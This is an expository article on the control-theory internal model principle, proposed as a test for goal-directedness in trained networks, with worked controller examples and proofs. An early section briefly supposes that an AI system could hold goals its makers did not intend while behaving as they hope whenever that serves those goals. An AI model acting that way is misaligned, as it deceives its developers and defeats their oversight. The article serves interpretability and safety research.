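# The internal model principle from control theory as a test for goal-directed networks

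## What would it mean to test a trained network for a goal?

The internal model principle is a family of theorems in control theory, the mathematics of keeping machines and other systems on target. Informally, it says that a good controller contains a model of the outside process that generates the signals it has to track (Wonham, 2018, *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*). Formal versions have appeared in the engineering literature since the 1970s. More recently, the principle has attracted people who want to know when a neural network that acts like an agent also has the inner workings of one. If holding something on target requires a particular structure, finding that structure inside a network might be evidence that the network has a goal.

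Behaviour alone rarely settles whether a system has a goal. As Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) point out in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, people readily say that a thermostat is "trying" to keep a room warm, and the description helps to predict the thermostat's behaviour whether or not any part of it represents an intention. The same is true of an AI system that repairs software or navigates a maze.

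Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to these agents. They see two problems with relying on behaviour. A system may pursue a task but fail because the task is too hard for it. A system may also have goals its makers did not intend, yet behave exactly as they hope whenever doing so serves those goals.

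Experiments by Arghal and colleagues show how hard it is to infer a goal from behaviour. They had a language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, move step by step through a grid towards a goal square. The share of optimal moves fell as the grids grew larger and more cluttered. This probably reflects the difficulty of the puzzle, but a weaker pursuit of the goal would look much the same. The researchers then placed a key on grids that had no door for it to open. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. Collecting keys may have been a second goal, or the keys may merely have distracted the model. Because the moves fit both explanations, the researchers also examined what was happening inside the model.

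### A heated room

The vocabulary of control theory is easiest to learn from a house with a thermostat. Franklin, Powell and Emami-Naeini open their textbook with this example in *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*. When the room is too cold, the thermostat opens the gas valve and the furnace supplies heat faster than the house loses it. The temperature rises slightly above the setting, the thermostat shuts the valve, the room cools to slightly below the setting, and the cycle repeats.

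The *plant* is the system whose behaviour someone wants to control, here the room together with its furnace. The *controller*, or regulator, is the system that acts on the plant, here the thermostat. The *regulated variable* is the room temperature, and the *good set* is the set of states in which it counts as on target. A *disturbance* is an outside influence that pushes the temperature off target, such as a draught from an open door or heat loss through the walls on a cold night. The *exosystem* is the process that generates the disturbances. Here it is mostly the weather, which affects the room but which the thermostat cannot affect.

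Bin, Huang and colleagues (2021) write this arrangement as a set of equations in *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience*. The exosystem follows dw/dt = s(w), so the state of the weather, w, changes in a way that depends only on w. Control theorists call a system like this, with no outside input, *autonomous*. The plant follows dx/dt = f(w, x, u), so the state of the room, x, changes depending on the weather, its own present state and the controller's command, u. The error, e, depends on w and x. The controller receives some measurement of the situation and produces u. The designer must make e shrink to zero while keeping x within bounds, for every possible course of the weather.

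A thermostat does this by *feedback*: it measures the regulated variable and responds to the error. A *feedforward* controller responds to advance information about the disturbance. A heating system with a thermometer on the outside wall could turn up the furnace when a cold front arrives, before the room has cooled. Feedforward is faster, but it works only as well as its designer understands the plant. Franklin, Powell and Emami-Naeini give numbers for a car's cruise control set to 65 miles per hour. On a slope of 1%, a controller that ignores the speedometer lets the car slow by 5 miles per hour, whereas feedback cuts the effect of the slope by a factor of 101. Even on level ground, if the car responds to the throttle 10% less strongly than the designer assumed, a controller that ignores the speedometer will leave the speed 10% too low.

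In *Historical Introduction*, the opening chapter of a control theory textbook for physicists, Bechhoefer treats uncertainty as the main reason to use feedback and adds that some would call it the only one. Regulation is *robust* if it still succeeds when the parameters of the plant change slightly, as when somebody pushes a bookcase in front of the heating vent. The strongest versions of the internal model principle concern robust regulation.

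In control theory, an *internal model* is a part of the controller that reproduces the dynamics of the exosystem. In the house, it might be a component whose state rises and falls over 24 hours in step with the outdoor temperature. AI researchers more often speak of a *world model*, a broader term for something that predicts how the environment will change, usually given an action. A world model for the house would predict how warm the room will be if the furnace runs for another ten minutes. A component that only follows the daily cycle doesn't contain that information, so evidence for an internal model is not necessarily evidence for a world model.

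### Inside a trained network

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units, each of which combines numbers from other units and passes on a result. The *weights* are the numbers that fix how strongly one unit affects another. A training procedure sets the weights, rather than engineers choosing them by hand. It adjusts them a little at a time, in whichever direction improves the network's score on some task, until the score is good enough. After that the weights usually stay fixed, but the network's *internal activity*, the values its units take as it processes an input, changes from moment to moment.

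The network's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. Arghal and colleagues write it as π_θ(a | s), the probability that an agent with parameters θ takes action a in situation s. A maze-walking agent's actions are steps, while a language model's are pieces of text, some of which may be commands to a computer.

A researcher with access to a network can in principle record every weight and every value in it, but it is hard to work out what the numbers stand for. A common tool for this is the *probe*, a simple model that researchers train to estimate some quantity, such as the agent's position in the maze, from the network's internal activity.

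Bechhoefer describes the feedback loop as a theoretical construct that an observer imposes on a system. The construct is easy to apply when wires connect a controller in one box to a sensor in another. Picking out the governor among the rods and wheels of Watt's steam engine takes more effort, and in biophysics, identifying feedback loops is a research topic in its own right. A trained network is more like the biophysical systems. Its designers know how the units connect, but training does not mark off one group of units as a controller, so finding one is a further step.

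### Does agent-like behaviour imply agent-like structure?

A network's policy describes its behaviour, and its weights and internal activity are part of its structure. Two networks with the same policy can have completely different structures. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair, 2024) applies this distinction to agents. A system shows agent behaviour when its presence changes the course of events, and the more specific the target it hits, the more agent-like the behaviour. Altair's working hypothesis is that agent structure has three parts: a world model that updates on observations, a planning module that proposes actions and uses the model to predict their results, and a representation of values that picks out the preferred result.

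It is easy to find goal-directed behaviour without goal-directed structure. In 1783, Jean-Simon Bonnemain patented a temperature controller that used a metal rod, which bent as the temperature changed, to steer a building towards a set temperature. The controller did no planning. Altair gives the example of a maze without loops, which anyone can solve by keeping to the left wall. A policy that follows this rule always reaches the end, but a researcher who looked inside it for a map of the maze would not find one.

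Lookup tables are a more awkward case, because any policy that performs well could be replaced by a giant table that lists every possible sequence of observations with the action to take after each. The table would produce identical behaviour but have no real structure. Altair suggests excluding such tables by limiting the length of the policy's description, because the number of rows grows exponentially with time. The table for a thermostat that registered only "too cold" or "warm enough" once a minute would need more than a billion billion rows to cover an hour. Another option is to require success in a wider class of environments, where a finite table may lack the necessary rows.

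Scott Garrabrant asked in 2019 whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. The version of this question that drew most attention is in Wentworth (2022), *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*. Wentworth hopes to show that if a system robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small portion of their possible states, then it very likely contains a world model and a search process, with the probability approaching 1 as the system grows larger or optimises harder.

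Wentworth defines a search process as a subsystem that accepts a problem or goal, from a fairly broad range, and returns a plan that solves it. He does not mean a procedure that lists every possible action and checks the consequences. The subsystem must be modular, meaning that, apart from noise, it exchanges information with everything else only through the goal it receives and the plan it returns. The world model should be a subsystem in the same sense, taking in observations and answering queries from the search. Because the conclusion concerns structure, he does not count a proof that a system merely behaves *as if* it contained these subsystems.

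Readers of the post proposed counterexamples. A nuclear bomb reliably changes its surroundings without planning, though it is doubtful that the resulting chaos counts as a small portion of the possible states. A computer running a prepared attack on other machines steers distant events only until somebody patches the flaw it exploits, which suggests that it isn't robust.

One commenter raised a harder problem by describing an agent whose model and planning are thoroughly mixed together. The agent starts with a plan, draws a batch of candidate models of the world and scores each by how well it does as a model. It then adjusts the plan slightly for every candidate, giving more weight to those with better scores, and repeats the procedure. In the long run the plan should match the one that an agent with an explicit model of the world would reach, but an investigator would find no such model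 stored in memory. This method generally needs more computation than keeping the model and planning separate, so real systems might tend to separate them, but that would have to be proved.

Nobody has proved the general claim. Thomas Kwa offered $5,000 in 2022 for a precise statement and a proof. Two years later, Altair wrote that the idea was not yet a conjecture because most of its terms were undefined. Altair would ideally want a formula for the minimum amount of agent structure a network must contain, given its size, how long it ran and how well it performed.

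Dovetail's *Agent structure problem*, a short page by a research group, argues that either answer would be useful. If the claim is mostly true, outside observers can put a bound on how agentic a system is. If it is false, some systems perform reliably across many environments without being agents, and Dovetail infers that these would be less dangerous. This inference assumes, as Dovetail acknowledges, that agents are much more dangerous than other AI systems.

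### Selection theorems

A proof of the claim would be what *Selection Theorems* (Wentworth, 2021) calls a *selection theorem*, a result about which internal structure a process such as natural selection, AI training or market competition will favor across a broad class of environments. The theorem need not mention selection. It can state a property that all the best-performing systems share, since training looks for good performance and would therefore favor systems with that property.

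His standard illustration comes from the coherence theorems of decision theory. One strategy dominates another if it does at least as well in every case and better in some. The theorems show that, for an agent facing bets, any undominated strategy is equivalent to maximising expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how good the outcomes are. If training weeds out dominated strategies, it should leave agents that fit this description. But the theorems establish only that the behaviour is equivalent. An agent can behave this way without a utility function stored anywhere inside it, so the theorems would not count under the rules of the agent-like structure problem.

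The internal model principle looked more promising. Its usual one-line statement is that a feedback regulator must incorporate a dynamic model of its environment. Harwood (2025), in *The Internal Model Principle*, remarks that "every word needs a footnote", but the principle has the right general form for this test. It starts from a behaviour that resembles optimisation, keeping a variable on target, and draws a conclusion about the controller's internal structure, meaning its states and how they change. More recent theorems draw a similar conclusion about agents that are competent at many goals.

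The principle has also been applied to systems that nobody designed. Engineers mostly use it to build controllers, but Bin and colleagues note that biologists and neuroscientists use it for analysis, because they can work out from a necessary condition what to expect and where to look. They also describe the principle as a template for many theorems, each with its own setting, so anyone who applies it to a network has to specify which theorem they mean.

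### Three claims

To use the principle as a test for goals, a researcher would identify something that a network keeps on target, work out what disturbs it, and look inside the network for a model of the disturbances. The inference from a positive result to a goal relies on three claims:

1. Robust regulation requires an internal model.
2. Researchers can locate that model in a trained network.
3. Locating it is evidence that the network has a goal.

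Each can fail independently of the others. A network might keep a variable close to its target without meeting the conditions of any version of the theorem. For example, it might read the disturbance directly from its input and cancel it, as the heating system with the outdoor thermometer does. Nothing would then guarantee that the network has an internal model, although it might have one anyway.

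The theorem might also apply and the search still find nothing. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) reports an experiment with up to 1,000 small networks, each trained on one of two tasks. Neither a simple classifier nor a more flexible one could tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The paper concludes that goals are not directly encoded, because too many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. That is a broad conclusion to draw from two tasks and very simple networks, and a goal that can't be read from the weights could still show up in the network's activity. Sen Sharma and colleagues, for example, could often read a language model's next step in a coding task from its activity before it began to write the code.

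Finally, a network could contain an internal model that researchers easily find and still have no goal. For example, a network that forecasts the weather may well reproduce the daily rise and fall of the outdoor temperature, but it does not use that model to keep any temperature steady.

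## What does the internal model principle prove for linear systems?

The claim that robust regulation requires an internal model is a theorem, and its most precise form is for *linear* systems, where every rate of change is a weighted sum of the states and inputs. In *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, Francis and Wonham (1975) proved that if a linear controller keeps the error at zero even after small changes in the system's parameters, it must use feedback of the regulated variable, and the feedback loop must contain a suitably duplicated model of the process that generates the disturbances and reference signals. A *reference signal* is a moving target, such as a thermostat setting that drops every night. Mathematically, it is much like a disturbance, because both push the error away from zero.

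### A constant disturbance

One equation is enough to show why robustness matters. Suppose that x is the number of degrees by which a room is too warm, and that

dx/dt = −x + u + d.

The term −x represents heat escaping through the walls, u is the controller's command to a device that can heat or cool, and d = 1 is steady sunshine through a window. The target is x = 0. Without a controller, the room settles where −x + 1 = 0, one degree too warm.

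A *proportional* controller sets its output in proportion to the error, for example u = −9x. The equation becomes dx/dt = −10x + 1, and the room settles at x = 0.1. It can't settle at 0, because the controller would stop cooling there and the sunshine would warm the room again. Raising the multiplier, or *gain*, from 9 to 99 cuts the error to 0.01 but does not remove it. As Wonham recounts, this limitation followed from the feedback theory that Bell Telephone Laboratories had helped establish by the 1930s.

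An *integral* controller adds up the error over time in its own state, z, so dz/dt = x. Its command is u = −z. While the room is too warm, z grows and the cooling gets stronger. The system can come to rest only when dz/dt = 0, which means x = 0. The room's equation then gives z = 1, so the command settles at −1, which equals −d. The system does come to rest, because any oscillations shrink in proportion to e^(−t/2). Integral action is the "I" in PID (proportional-integral-derivative) control, a standard industrial design.

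A feedforward controller with a sunlight sensor could set u = −d. Then dx/dt = −x, and x decays to 0. This controller has no state and therefore no internal model, yet it regulates perfectly.

Now suppose the actuator, which carries out the commands, delivers only 95% of each one. The plant becomes dx/dt = −x + 0.95u + d.

| Controller | Command | Final error, actuator at 100% | Final error, actuator at 95% |
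|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Proportional | −9x | 0.1 | 0.105 |
| Feedforward | −d | 0 | 0.05 |
| Integral | −z, where dz/dt = x | 0 | 0 |

The feedforward controller now cancels only 95% of the sunshine, and it can't correct the remaining error because it doesn't measure it. In the integral controller, z keeps rising until it reaches 1/0.95, about 1.053, and the error is zero again. A controller can therefore regulate perfectly without an internal model, but it needs one if the regulation must be robust, because robustness rules out feedforward.

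The integral controller contains a model of a constant disturbance. The disturbance d obeys dd/dt = 0, and once the error is zero, the controller's state z obeys the same equation, dz/dt = 0.

### The exact statement

The general theorem concerns a system of this form:

- Exosystem: dw/dt = Sw
- Plant: dx/dt = Ax + Bu + Pw
- Error: e = Cx + Qw
- Controller: dz/dt = Fz + Ge, with command u = Hz

The lower-case letters now stand for lists of numbers, and the capitals for matrices of fixed weights. The *eigenvalues* of S determine which signals the exosystem can generate. An eigenvalue λ gives signals of the form e^(λt), so 0 gives a constant, and the pair ±iω gives an oscillation of frequency ω.

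The theorem assumes the following:

1. No eigenvalue of S has a negative real part. Such an eigenvalue would produce a disturbance that dies away by itself, which any stable loop can handle.
2. With the exosystem disconnected, the plant and controller together return to rest.
3. The error tends to zero from every starting state of the exosystem, plant and controller.
4. The error still tends to zero after any sufficiently small change in A, B, C, P and Q. The exosystem's matrix S stays the same.

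The conclusion is that F contains at least p copies of the dynamics of S, where p is the number of regulated variables. If the eigenvalues of S are all different, this means each is also an eigenvalue of F, with at least p independent eigenvectors.

The converse also holds. Hämäläinen and Pohjolainen state in *The Structure of Robust Controllers for Distributed Parameter Systems* that an error feedback controller that stabilises the loop regulates robustly if and only if it contains the duplicated model.

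A controller needs at least one copy because it must keep cancelling a disturbance that continues after the error reaches zero. At zero error, the controller receives no input, so dz/dt = Fz. It can keep producing the cancelling command only if these dynamics generate the right kind of signal.

This argument doesn't assume robustness and applies to any controller whose only input is the error, which is why Wonham divides the principle into two assertions. The first is that a controller that works by error feedback and regulates perfectly contains an internal model. The second is that a controller that regulates perfectly and robustly must work by error feedback and must contain an internal model. The feedforward controller contradicts neither assertion, because it measures the sunlight instead of the error and its regulation is not robust.

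Several researchers were working on the problem at about the same time. *Synthesis of multivariable regulators* (Francis, Sebakhy and Wonham, 1974) already had "the internal model principle" in its subtitle, and a shortened version had appeared at a conference in October 1973. The technical report *Robust Solution of the Linear Servomechanism Problem* (1974) extended earlier results on constant signals to arbitrary ones. *The internal model principle of control theory* (Francis and Wonham, 1976) also covered weakly nonlinear systems with step disturbances.

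Davison (1976), in *The robust control of a servomechanism problem for linear time-invariant multivariable systems*, derived the same principle by a more direct algebraic route. He allowed any change to the plant, large or small, that leaves the whole loop stable. He showed that every robust controller consists of a *servocompensator* and a *stabilising compensator*. The servocompensator generalises the integrator. It takes in the error and contains a copy of the same subsystem for each regulated variable. The stabilising compensator serves only to keep the loop stable.

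An example from a 2018 Purdue University handout by Żak, also called *The Internal Model Principle*, shows why a controller needs a stable loop as well as a model of its target. The plant is dx/dt = −2x + u, and the target is a ramp that rises by one unit per unit of time. With a single integrator, which models constants, x ends up permanently 2 units behind the ramp. Two integrators in a row can generate a ramp, but connecting them directly to this plant makes the loop unstable, and the error swings more and more widely. One remedy is to add the first integrator's output to the command as well, which stabilizes the loop and brings the error to zero.

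Davison also found two conditions that a system must meet for a robust controller to exist. It must have at least as many independent commands as regulated variables, and the controller must be able to measure the regulated variables. "Almost all" systems that meet both conditions have a robust controller.

### Why several outputs need several copies

If two rooms like the one above are in the same sunshine, a single integrator could serve both by adding up the error in one room and sending the same command to both cooling devices. Both errors go to zero as long as the rooms are identical. But if the actuator in the unmeasured room weakens to 95%, that room settles at an error of 0.05, the same error the feedforward controller left. Feeding the average of the two errors to the integrator doesn't solve the problem, because the average can be zero while one room is too warm and the other too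 cold. Each room needs its own integrator, even though both integrators model the same sunshine.

More generally, a small change in the plant alters the combination of commands that would cancel the disturbance. With p regulated variables, that combination can shift in p independent directions, so the controller needs p separately adjustable copies to follow it. Paunonen and Pohjolainen (2013), in *Reduced Order Internal Models in Robust Output Regulation*, proved that the controller needs all p copies even if it only has to tolerate all arbitrarily small changes of a simple type, known as rank-one, in one of the plant's matrices.

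If only certain changes can happen, fewer copies may be enough. Paunonen and Pohjolainen describe three identical shock absorbers that must follow the same oscillating signal. Their simplest controller has one copy of the oscillation. It measures the error of only the first absorber and sends the same command to all three. It keeps working after any change that affects all three responses at that frequency equally, as long as the loop stays stable. If the first absorber can change independently of the others, the controller needs at least two copies.

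With a constant target, however, one copy is enough even if each absorber's damping changes separately, because damping affects how an absorber moves but not where it comes to rest. The amount of internal structure the theorem guarantees therefore depends on which changes the controller can withstand, so calling it "robust" is not specific enough.

Laakkonen (2017) proves in *Robust Regulation of MIMO systems* that the model is necessary. The proof uses only reference signals, so a controller that tracks moving targets needs the model even if nothing disturbs the plant. He notes that the full condition may be too strong when there are disturbances but no reference signals.

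### An oscillating disturbance

If the steady sunshine is replaced by a disturbance that rises and falls, d = sin t, the integral controller does worse than no controller. Its error settles into x = sin t, with an amplitude of 1, whereas the uncontrolled room would oscillate with an amplitude of about 0.71. An integrator can hold a constant command indefinitely, but it produces an oscillating command only if an oscillating error drives it.

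KTH's *Output regulation and internal model principle*, a chapter of course notes, gives an exosystem for such signals:

dw₁/dt = ωw₂ and dw₂/dt = −ωw₁, with d = w₁.

These equations fix the frequency ω but leave the amplitude and phase free, since those depend on the starting values of w₁ and w₂. A controller with a matching internal model copies the equations and adds the error as an input:

dz₁/dt = ωz₂ + x and dz₂/dt = −ωz₁, with u = −z₁.

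A non-zero error changes the amplitude and phase of the oscillation in z₁. The error disappears when z₁ matches d, and the controller then oscillates on its own. If the actuator weakens to 95% of its original strength, the oscillation in z₁ grows by a factor of 1/0.95 and the error returns to zero.

A short calculation shows that any linear error feedback controller for this plant needs the same ingredient. Write the disturbance as e^(iωt), the usual complex shorthand for an oscillation, and the resulting error as Xe^(iωt). Let K(iω) be the factor by which the controller multiplies an error of that frequency, so that u = −K(iω)x. Substituting these into the room's equation gives

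X = 1 / (1 + iω + K(iω)).

The error is zero only if K is infinite at iω. Engineers call a point where K becomes infinite a *pole*, and a controller with real-valued parameters that has a pole at iω must also have one at −iω. The oscillating controller, K(s) = s/(s² + ω²), has poles at those two points. The integrator, K(s) = 1/s, has only one pole, at 0. An infinite K at iω means that the controller can sustain an oscillation with no input, as a frictionless pendulum would, not that its command is infinite.

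For some plants, no controller can regulate the output. The KTH notes require that the plant's *zeros*, the frequencies at which its regulated output doesn't respond to commands, differ from the eigenvalues of the exosystem. If a room's temperature could not respond to a daily cycle of heating and cooling, no command could cancel the effect of a daily cycle in the weather.

Perfect regulation requires the controller's oscillator to match the disturbance's frequency exactly. If the disturbance has frequency 1 but the oscillator runs at 1.01, K(i) is about 50i instead of infinite, and an error with an amplitude of about 0.02 remains. At 1.05 the error is about 0.09. These errors are much smaller than 0.71, so an approximate model is still useful. *Approximate robust output regulation of boundary control systems* (2017) notes that, for a much wider class of plants, the controller must also contain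 an exact internal model and so tolerates only rather specific changes to its own dynamics. The robustness guarantee covers changes to the plant, but not to the model. Some designs handle an unknown frequency by tuning the oscillator automatically.

An internal model of a constant disturbance can't have the wrong frequency, but its integrator can leak. If dz/dt = x − 0.01z, the room with steady sunshine settles at an error of about 0.01. A proportional controller with a gain of 99 does equally well without an internal model, and a gain of 999 reduces the error to 0.001. The theorem requires the error to go exactly to zero, which seriously limits its use as a test on trained networks, because they usually keep things only approximately on target.

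An exact model can also be very large. *The Internal Model Principle for Systems with Unbounded Control and Observation* (Paunonen and Pohjolainen, 2014) considers arbitrary continuous periodic signals, which matter for disk drives and robot arms. An exosystem needs infinitely many frequencies to generate all such signals, and so does an internal model that reproduces the exosystem.

### What the model leaves out

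The theorem requires a model only of the process that generates the disturbance, which can be a very small part of the world. The integrator in the sunny room contains no information about windows, walls or the sun. It would cancel a steady draught or the heat from a computer in the same way, because all of these disturbances are constant. This would be true whether the integrator was an electronic circuit or, as in some bacteria, a network of chemical reactions.

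The theorem guarantees that the controller's state changes in the same way as the disturbance, but not that their values are equal. When the actuator delivered 95% of each command, the integrator's stored value z settled at 1.053 although d was 1, because z is the command needed to cancel the sunshine through this particular actuator. A researcher who searched a controller's states for an accurate estimate of the sunshine might therefore not find one.

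Cognitive scientists often use "internal model" more ambitiously, to mean an agent's probabilistic beliefs about its environment. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) points out that the formal relation between these models and those of control theory is unclear, although people describe both as helping a system counteract disturbances.

The theorem also doesn't require the controller to contain a model of the plant. Hämäläinen and Pohjolainen describe one way to build the stabilising part of a controller that does include such a model, using an *observer*, a subsystem that simulates the plant to estimate the parts of its state that the controller can't measure. But when the plant is stable by itself and the exosystem is finite, feedback from the servocompensator alone can stabilise the loop. A controller that measures the plant's whole state doesn't need an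 observer either. In the standard design used in *Data-Driven Output Regulation via Internal Model Principle* (2024), those measurements feed directly into the command, while the internal model still receives only the error.

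## What does the general version prove, and what does it assume?

Trained networks are not linear, so the theorem that Francis and Wonham proved in 1975 does not apply to them directly. *Towards an Abstract Internal Model Principle* (Wonham, 1976) gives a far more general version for abstract automata, which are systems with a set of states and a rule for getting from one state to the next. Wonham restated it in his 2018 note, and *Algebraic Preliminaries*, the first chapter of a 2019 textbook by Wonham and Cai, sketches it for "plain sets and functions". The states can be temperatures, squares on a board or patterns of activity in a network. The proof uses no distances, frequencies or rates of change, so its conclusion depends almost entirely on the theorem's conditions.

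### The joint system

Time runs in steps. At every step the exosystem has a state w, the plant a state x and the controller a state z. Together these make up the *joint state*, s = (w, x, z). The theorem needs four more ingredients:

- The *update map* α turns each joint state into the next one, α(s).
- The exosystem's own update map, α_E, turns w into the next exosystem state. It depends on w alone, because the exosystem is autonomous.
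- The *projection* γ keeps the controller's state and drops the rest, so γ(s) = z.
- The good set K consists of the joint states in which the error is zero.

The update map is deterministic, so each joint state always has the same successor. The map also includes every effect that one part has on another, so the controller's commands don't appear separately. As Harwood points out in *Seven ways to improve the internal model principle*, the theorem doesn't require the controller to affect its surroundings.

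A system can be in K at one step and outside it at the next. Suppose the integral controller from the sunny room adds a fraction of the latest error to its stored value z once a minute. As the room goes from too warm to too cold, it may be at exactly the right temperature for one step before z has settled at the value that cancels the sunshine. The joint state is in K at that step but leaves K at the next.

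### Four conditions

*Internal stability* means that, from any starting point, the joint state enters a particular set A after finitely many steps and never leaves it. A must be a copy of the exosystem, meaning that it contains exactly one joint state for each exosystem state, and one step of α within A matches one step of α_E. Once the joint state is in A, the exosystem's state therefore determines the states of the plant and the controller, regardless of how they started.

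*Perfect regulation* means that A lies inside K. Once the system has settled, the error is zero at every step.

*Error feedback* means, informally, that outside events drive the controller only when the error is not zero. A controller whose only input is the error has this property automatically. The formal condition is that for any two joint states s and s′ in K,

if γ(s) = γ(s′), then γ(α(s)) = γ(α(s′)).

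Within the good set K, the controller's present state determines its next one, so the controller is autonomous there. Wonham states this condition using *equivalence relations*, which group joint states that share some feature. Within K, grouping by the controller's present state must be at least as fine as grouping by its next state.

*Detectability* means that any two different joint states in A eventually produce different controller states. If s and s′ are different, the sequences

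γ(s), γ(α(s)), γ(α(α(s))), …

and

γ(s′), γ(α(s′)), γ(α(α(s′))), …

must differ somewhere. An observer who knew the update map and watched only the controller, for as long as necessary, could then work out where the whole system had started.

### The proof

The theorem has three conclusions, and each takes only a few lines to prove.

The first is that the controller has an update rule of its own, α_C. Take any controller state z that occurs in K, choose a joint state s in K with γ(s) = z, and define

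α_C(z) = γ(α(s)).

Several joint states in K may share the same z, but error feedback guarantees that they all yield the same value of α_C(z). The equation fixes this value for every such z, so no other rule satisfies it.

The second conclusion is that this rule reproduces what the controller does in the settled system. Since A lies inside K, every s in A satisfies

α_C(γ(s)) = γ(α(s)).

The left side is the result of reading off the controller's state and then advancing it by the controller's own rule. The right side is the result of advancing the whole system and then reading off the controller's state. The two results agree, and because the joint state never leaves A, they still agree after any number of steps. If the joint state is in K but not in A, agreement is guaranteed for only one step.

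The third conclusion is that γ is one-to-one on A, meaning that no two settled joint states share a controller state. Suppose s and s′ in A share a controller state. Applying α_C to it repeatedly gives a single sequence of controller states, and by the second conclusion both s and s′ produce that sequence. Detectability then implies that s = s′.

Each exosystem state has its own joint state in A, and each of those has its own controller state. Chaining the two together gives a one-to-one map m from exosystem states to controller states, with

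α_C(m(w)) = m(α_E(w)).

The internal model consists of the controller states m(w) and the rule α_C. It is an exact copy of the exosystem with the states relabeled, so the controller must have at least as many states as the exosystem. A controller state need not have the same value as the exosystem state it corresponds to. With the weakened actuator, for example, the integrator's z settled at a different value from d.

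### A pursuit on a ring

A target moves around a ring of four squares, numbered 0 to 3, going one square to the right each turn and returning from 3 to 0. A pursuer stays on its square until the target lands there, and moves with it from then on. The target is the exosystem. The pursuer is both plant and controller, which is allowed because Wonham does not require the two to be sharply separated.

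A joint state is a pair (i, j), with the target on square i and the pursuer on square j. The update map sends (i, j) to (i + 1, j + 1) if i = j, and to (i + 1, j) otherwise, with addition modulo 4. The projection is γ(i, j) = j. Four of the 16 joint states are good: (0,0), (1,1), (2,2) and (3,3).

| Turn | Target | Pursuer | In the good set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | No |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | No |
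| 2 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The pursuer and target meet within three turns from any start and never separate, so A and K are the same set in this example. This set contains one joint state for each position of the target, as internal stability requires. It also contains only one joint state for each position of the pursuer, so error feedback and detectability both hold. The pursuer is not autonomous outside K. It is on square 2 in both (1,2) and (2,2), but it stays there after the first state and moves to square 3 after the second.

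The theorem gives α_C(j) = j + 1, the same rule the target follows. The internal model is the pursuer's own position, which advances one square a turn. The pursuer doesn't need a map of the ring or a stored record of the target.

Formally, error feedback concerns what an observer could compute from the pursuer's state, not what causes the pursuer to move. A second pursuer could look at the target every turn after meeting it and copy its move. It would have the same update map as the first, so the theorem would apply to it too. Harwood similarly complains that the theorem's notion of modelling is purely correlational. He expects a change in the outside world to cause a change in an agent's world model, which the theorem doesn't require.

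The model also leaves out the waiting that brings the pursuer to the target. If someone moved the target from (3,3) to square 1, the pursuer would stop for two turns until the target reached it again. This waiting is the most goal-directed thing the pursuer does, but it happens outside the good set, and the theorem describes only the settled system. Harwood considers this a serious gap, since an optimiser has to steer the world out of bad states and would presumably need a model of them.

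### What detectability adds

The first two conclusions hold without detectability, but they can then be true of a controller that contains no information about the exosystem.

A room could be so well insulated that it stays at the right temperature in any weather, with a controller that is just a box with a single state, "off". The system is then always in the good set. The controller's next state follows from its present one, since both are "off", so it has an update rule that agrees with what happens in the settled system. By the standard of the first two conclusions, the box models the weather. Detectability excludes this case because the box produces the same sequence of states on hot and cold days.

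The feedforward controller in the sunny room, which has no memory, fails for the same reason.

Detectability can also fail in part. Suppose the target on the ring carries a lamp that is on and off in alternate turns, and the pursuer ignores it. The exosystem now has eight states, and two settled joint states that differ only in the lamp lead to the same sequence of pursuer positions. Wonham notes that one could drop the detectability condition by replacing the exosystem with its "observable factor", which merges any states that the controller's behaviour never distinguishes. In the example, this removes the lamp's state from the exosystem and leaves the four positions, so the theorem holds again.

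Merging is reasonable if the exosystem is, as Wonham called it, a "convenient fiction" for specifying which disturbances a controller has to deal with. But it makes the condition very easy to satisfy. For the insulated room, merging leaves a single weather state, and the box becomes a perfect model of an outside world that never changes. A researcher has to find out how many exosystem states remain after merging to learn anything from the theorem.

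### Deriving autonomy from robustness

So far, error feedback has been an assumption. Wonham's second assertion is that robust regulation requires both error feedback and an internal model. Instead of assuming error feedback, it relies on an assumption about changes in the system's parameters.

Wonham first allows the controller's next state to depend on the exosystem and the plant as well as on the controller itself. He then lets the parameters change and requires stability, perfect regulation and detectability to hold after every change. Each change shifts the settled states of the exosystem, the plant and the controller, and he assumes that the three shifts can vary independently. He fixes the controller's shift and varies the other two, so the controller's present and next states stay the same. If the exosystem and the plant pass through all their states as he does this, the controller's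 next state can depend only on its present state, as error feedback requires.

Wonham calls this assumption Rich Parameter Perturbation, and it requires much more than the small parameter changes in the linear theorem. A plain set has no notion of a small change, so varying the parameters has to take the plant through all its states. The exosystem's dynamics stay the same in both versions, although a change of parameters can move it to a different trajectory.

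### A model of the environment or of the whole system?

In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl, Capucci and Virgo reconstruct the theorem to show which assumptions lead to which conclusions. They call the exosystem the environment and make four assumptions:

1. The environment is autonomous, the plant responds to the environment and the controller, and the controller responds to the plant.
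2. From every start, the joint state eventually enters a set of good states that it never leaves. This is the *attracting full system*.
3. Within the attracting full system, the controller is autonomous.
4. Each environment state that occurs in the attracting full system belongs to exactly one joint state there.

In the general version, one system models another if some map sends the states of the second onto the states of the first and is consistent with both update rules. A model may leave out detail, because the map can send many states to one. The map is part of an outside observer's description of the two systems, not a mechanism inside the controller.

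Assumptions 1 to 3 imply that the controller models the attracting full system, which includes the environment, the plant and the controller. The map from the full system to the model is the projection to controller states. A model of the environment alone requires a map from environment states to controller states, and without Assumption 4 an environment state might correspond to several controller states. Baltieri and colleagues consider the result about the full system stronger because they find Assumption 4 "hard to motivate in practice". In Wonham's version, Assumption 4 is part of internal stability, which requires one settled joint state for each exosystem state.

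A small change to the pursuit on the ring shows what can go wrong. Suppose the pursuer counts as on target if it is on the target's square or one square behind, and moves with the target in both cases. When the target is on square 2, the pursuer may be on square 2 or square 1, depending on how the chase began. The pursuer still follows the rule j → j + 1, and its position is still a simplified description of the joint state, but neither the pursuer's position nor the target's now determines the other.

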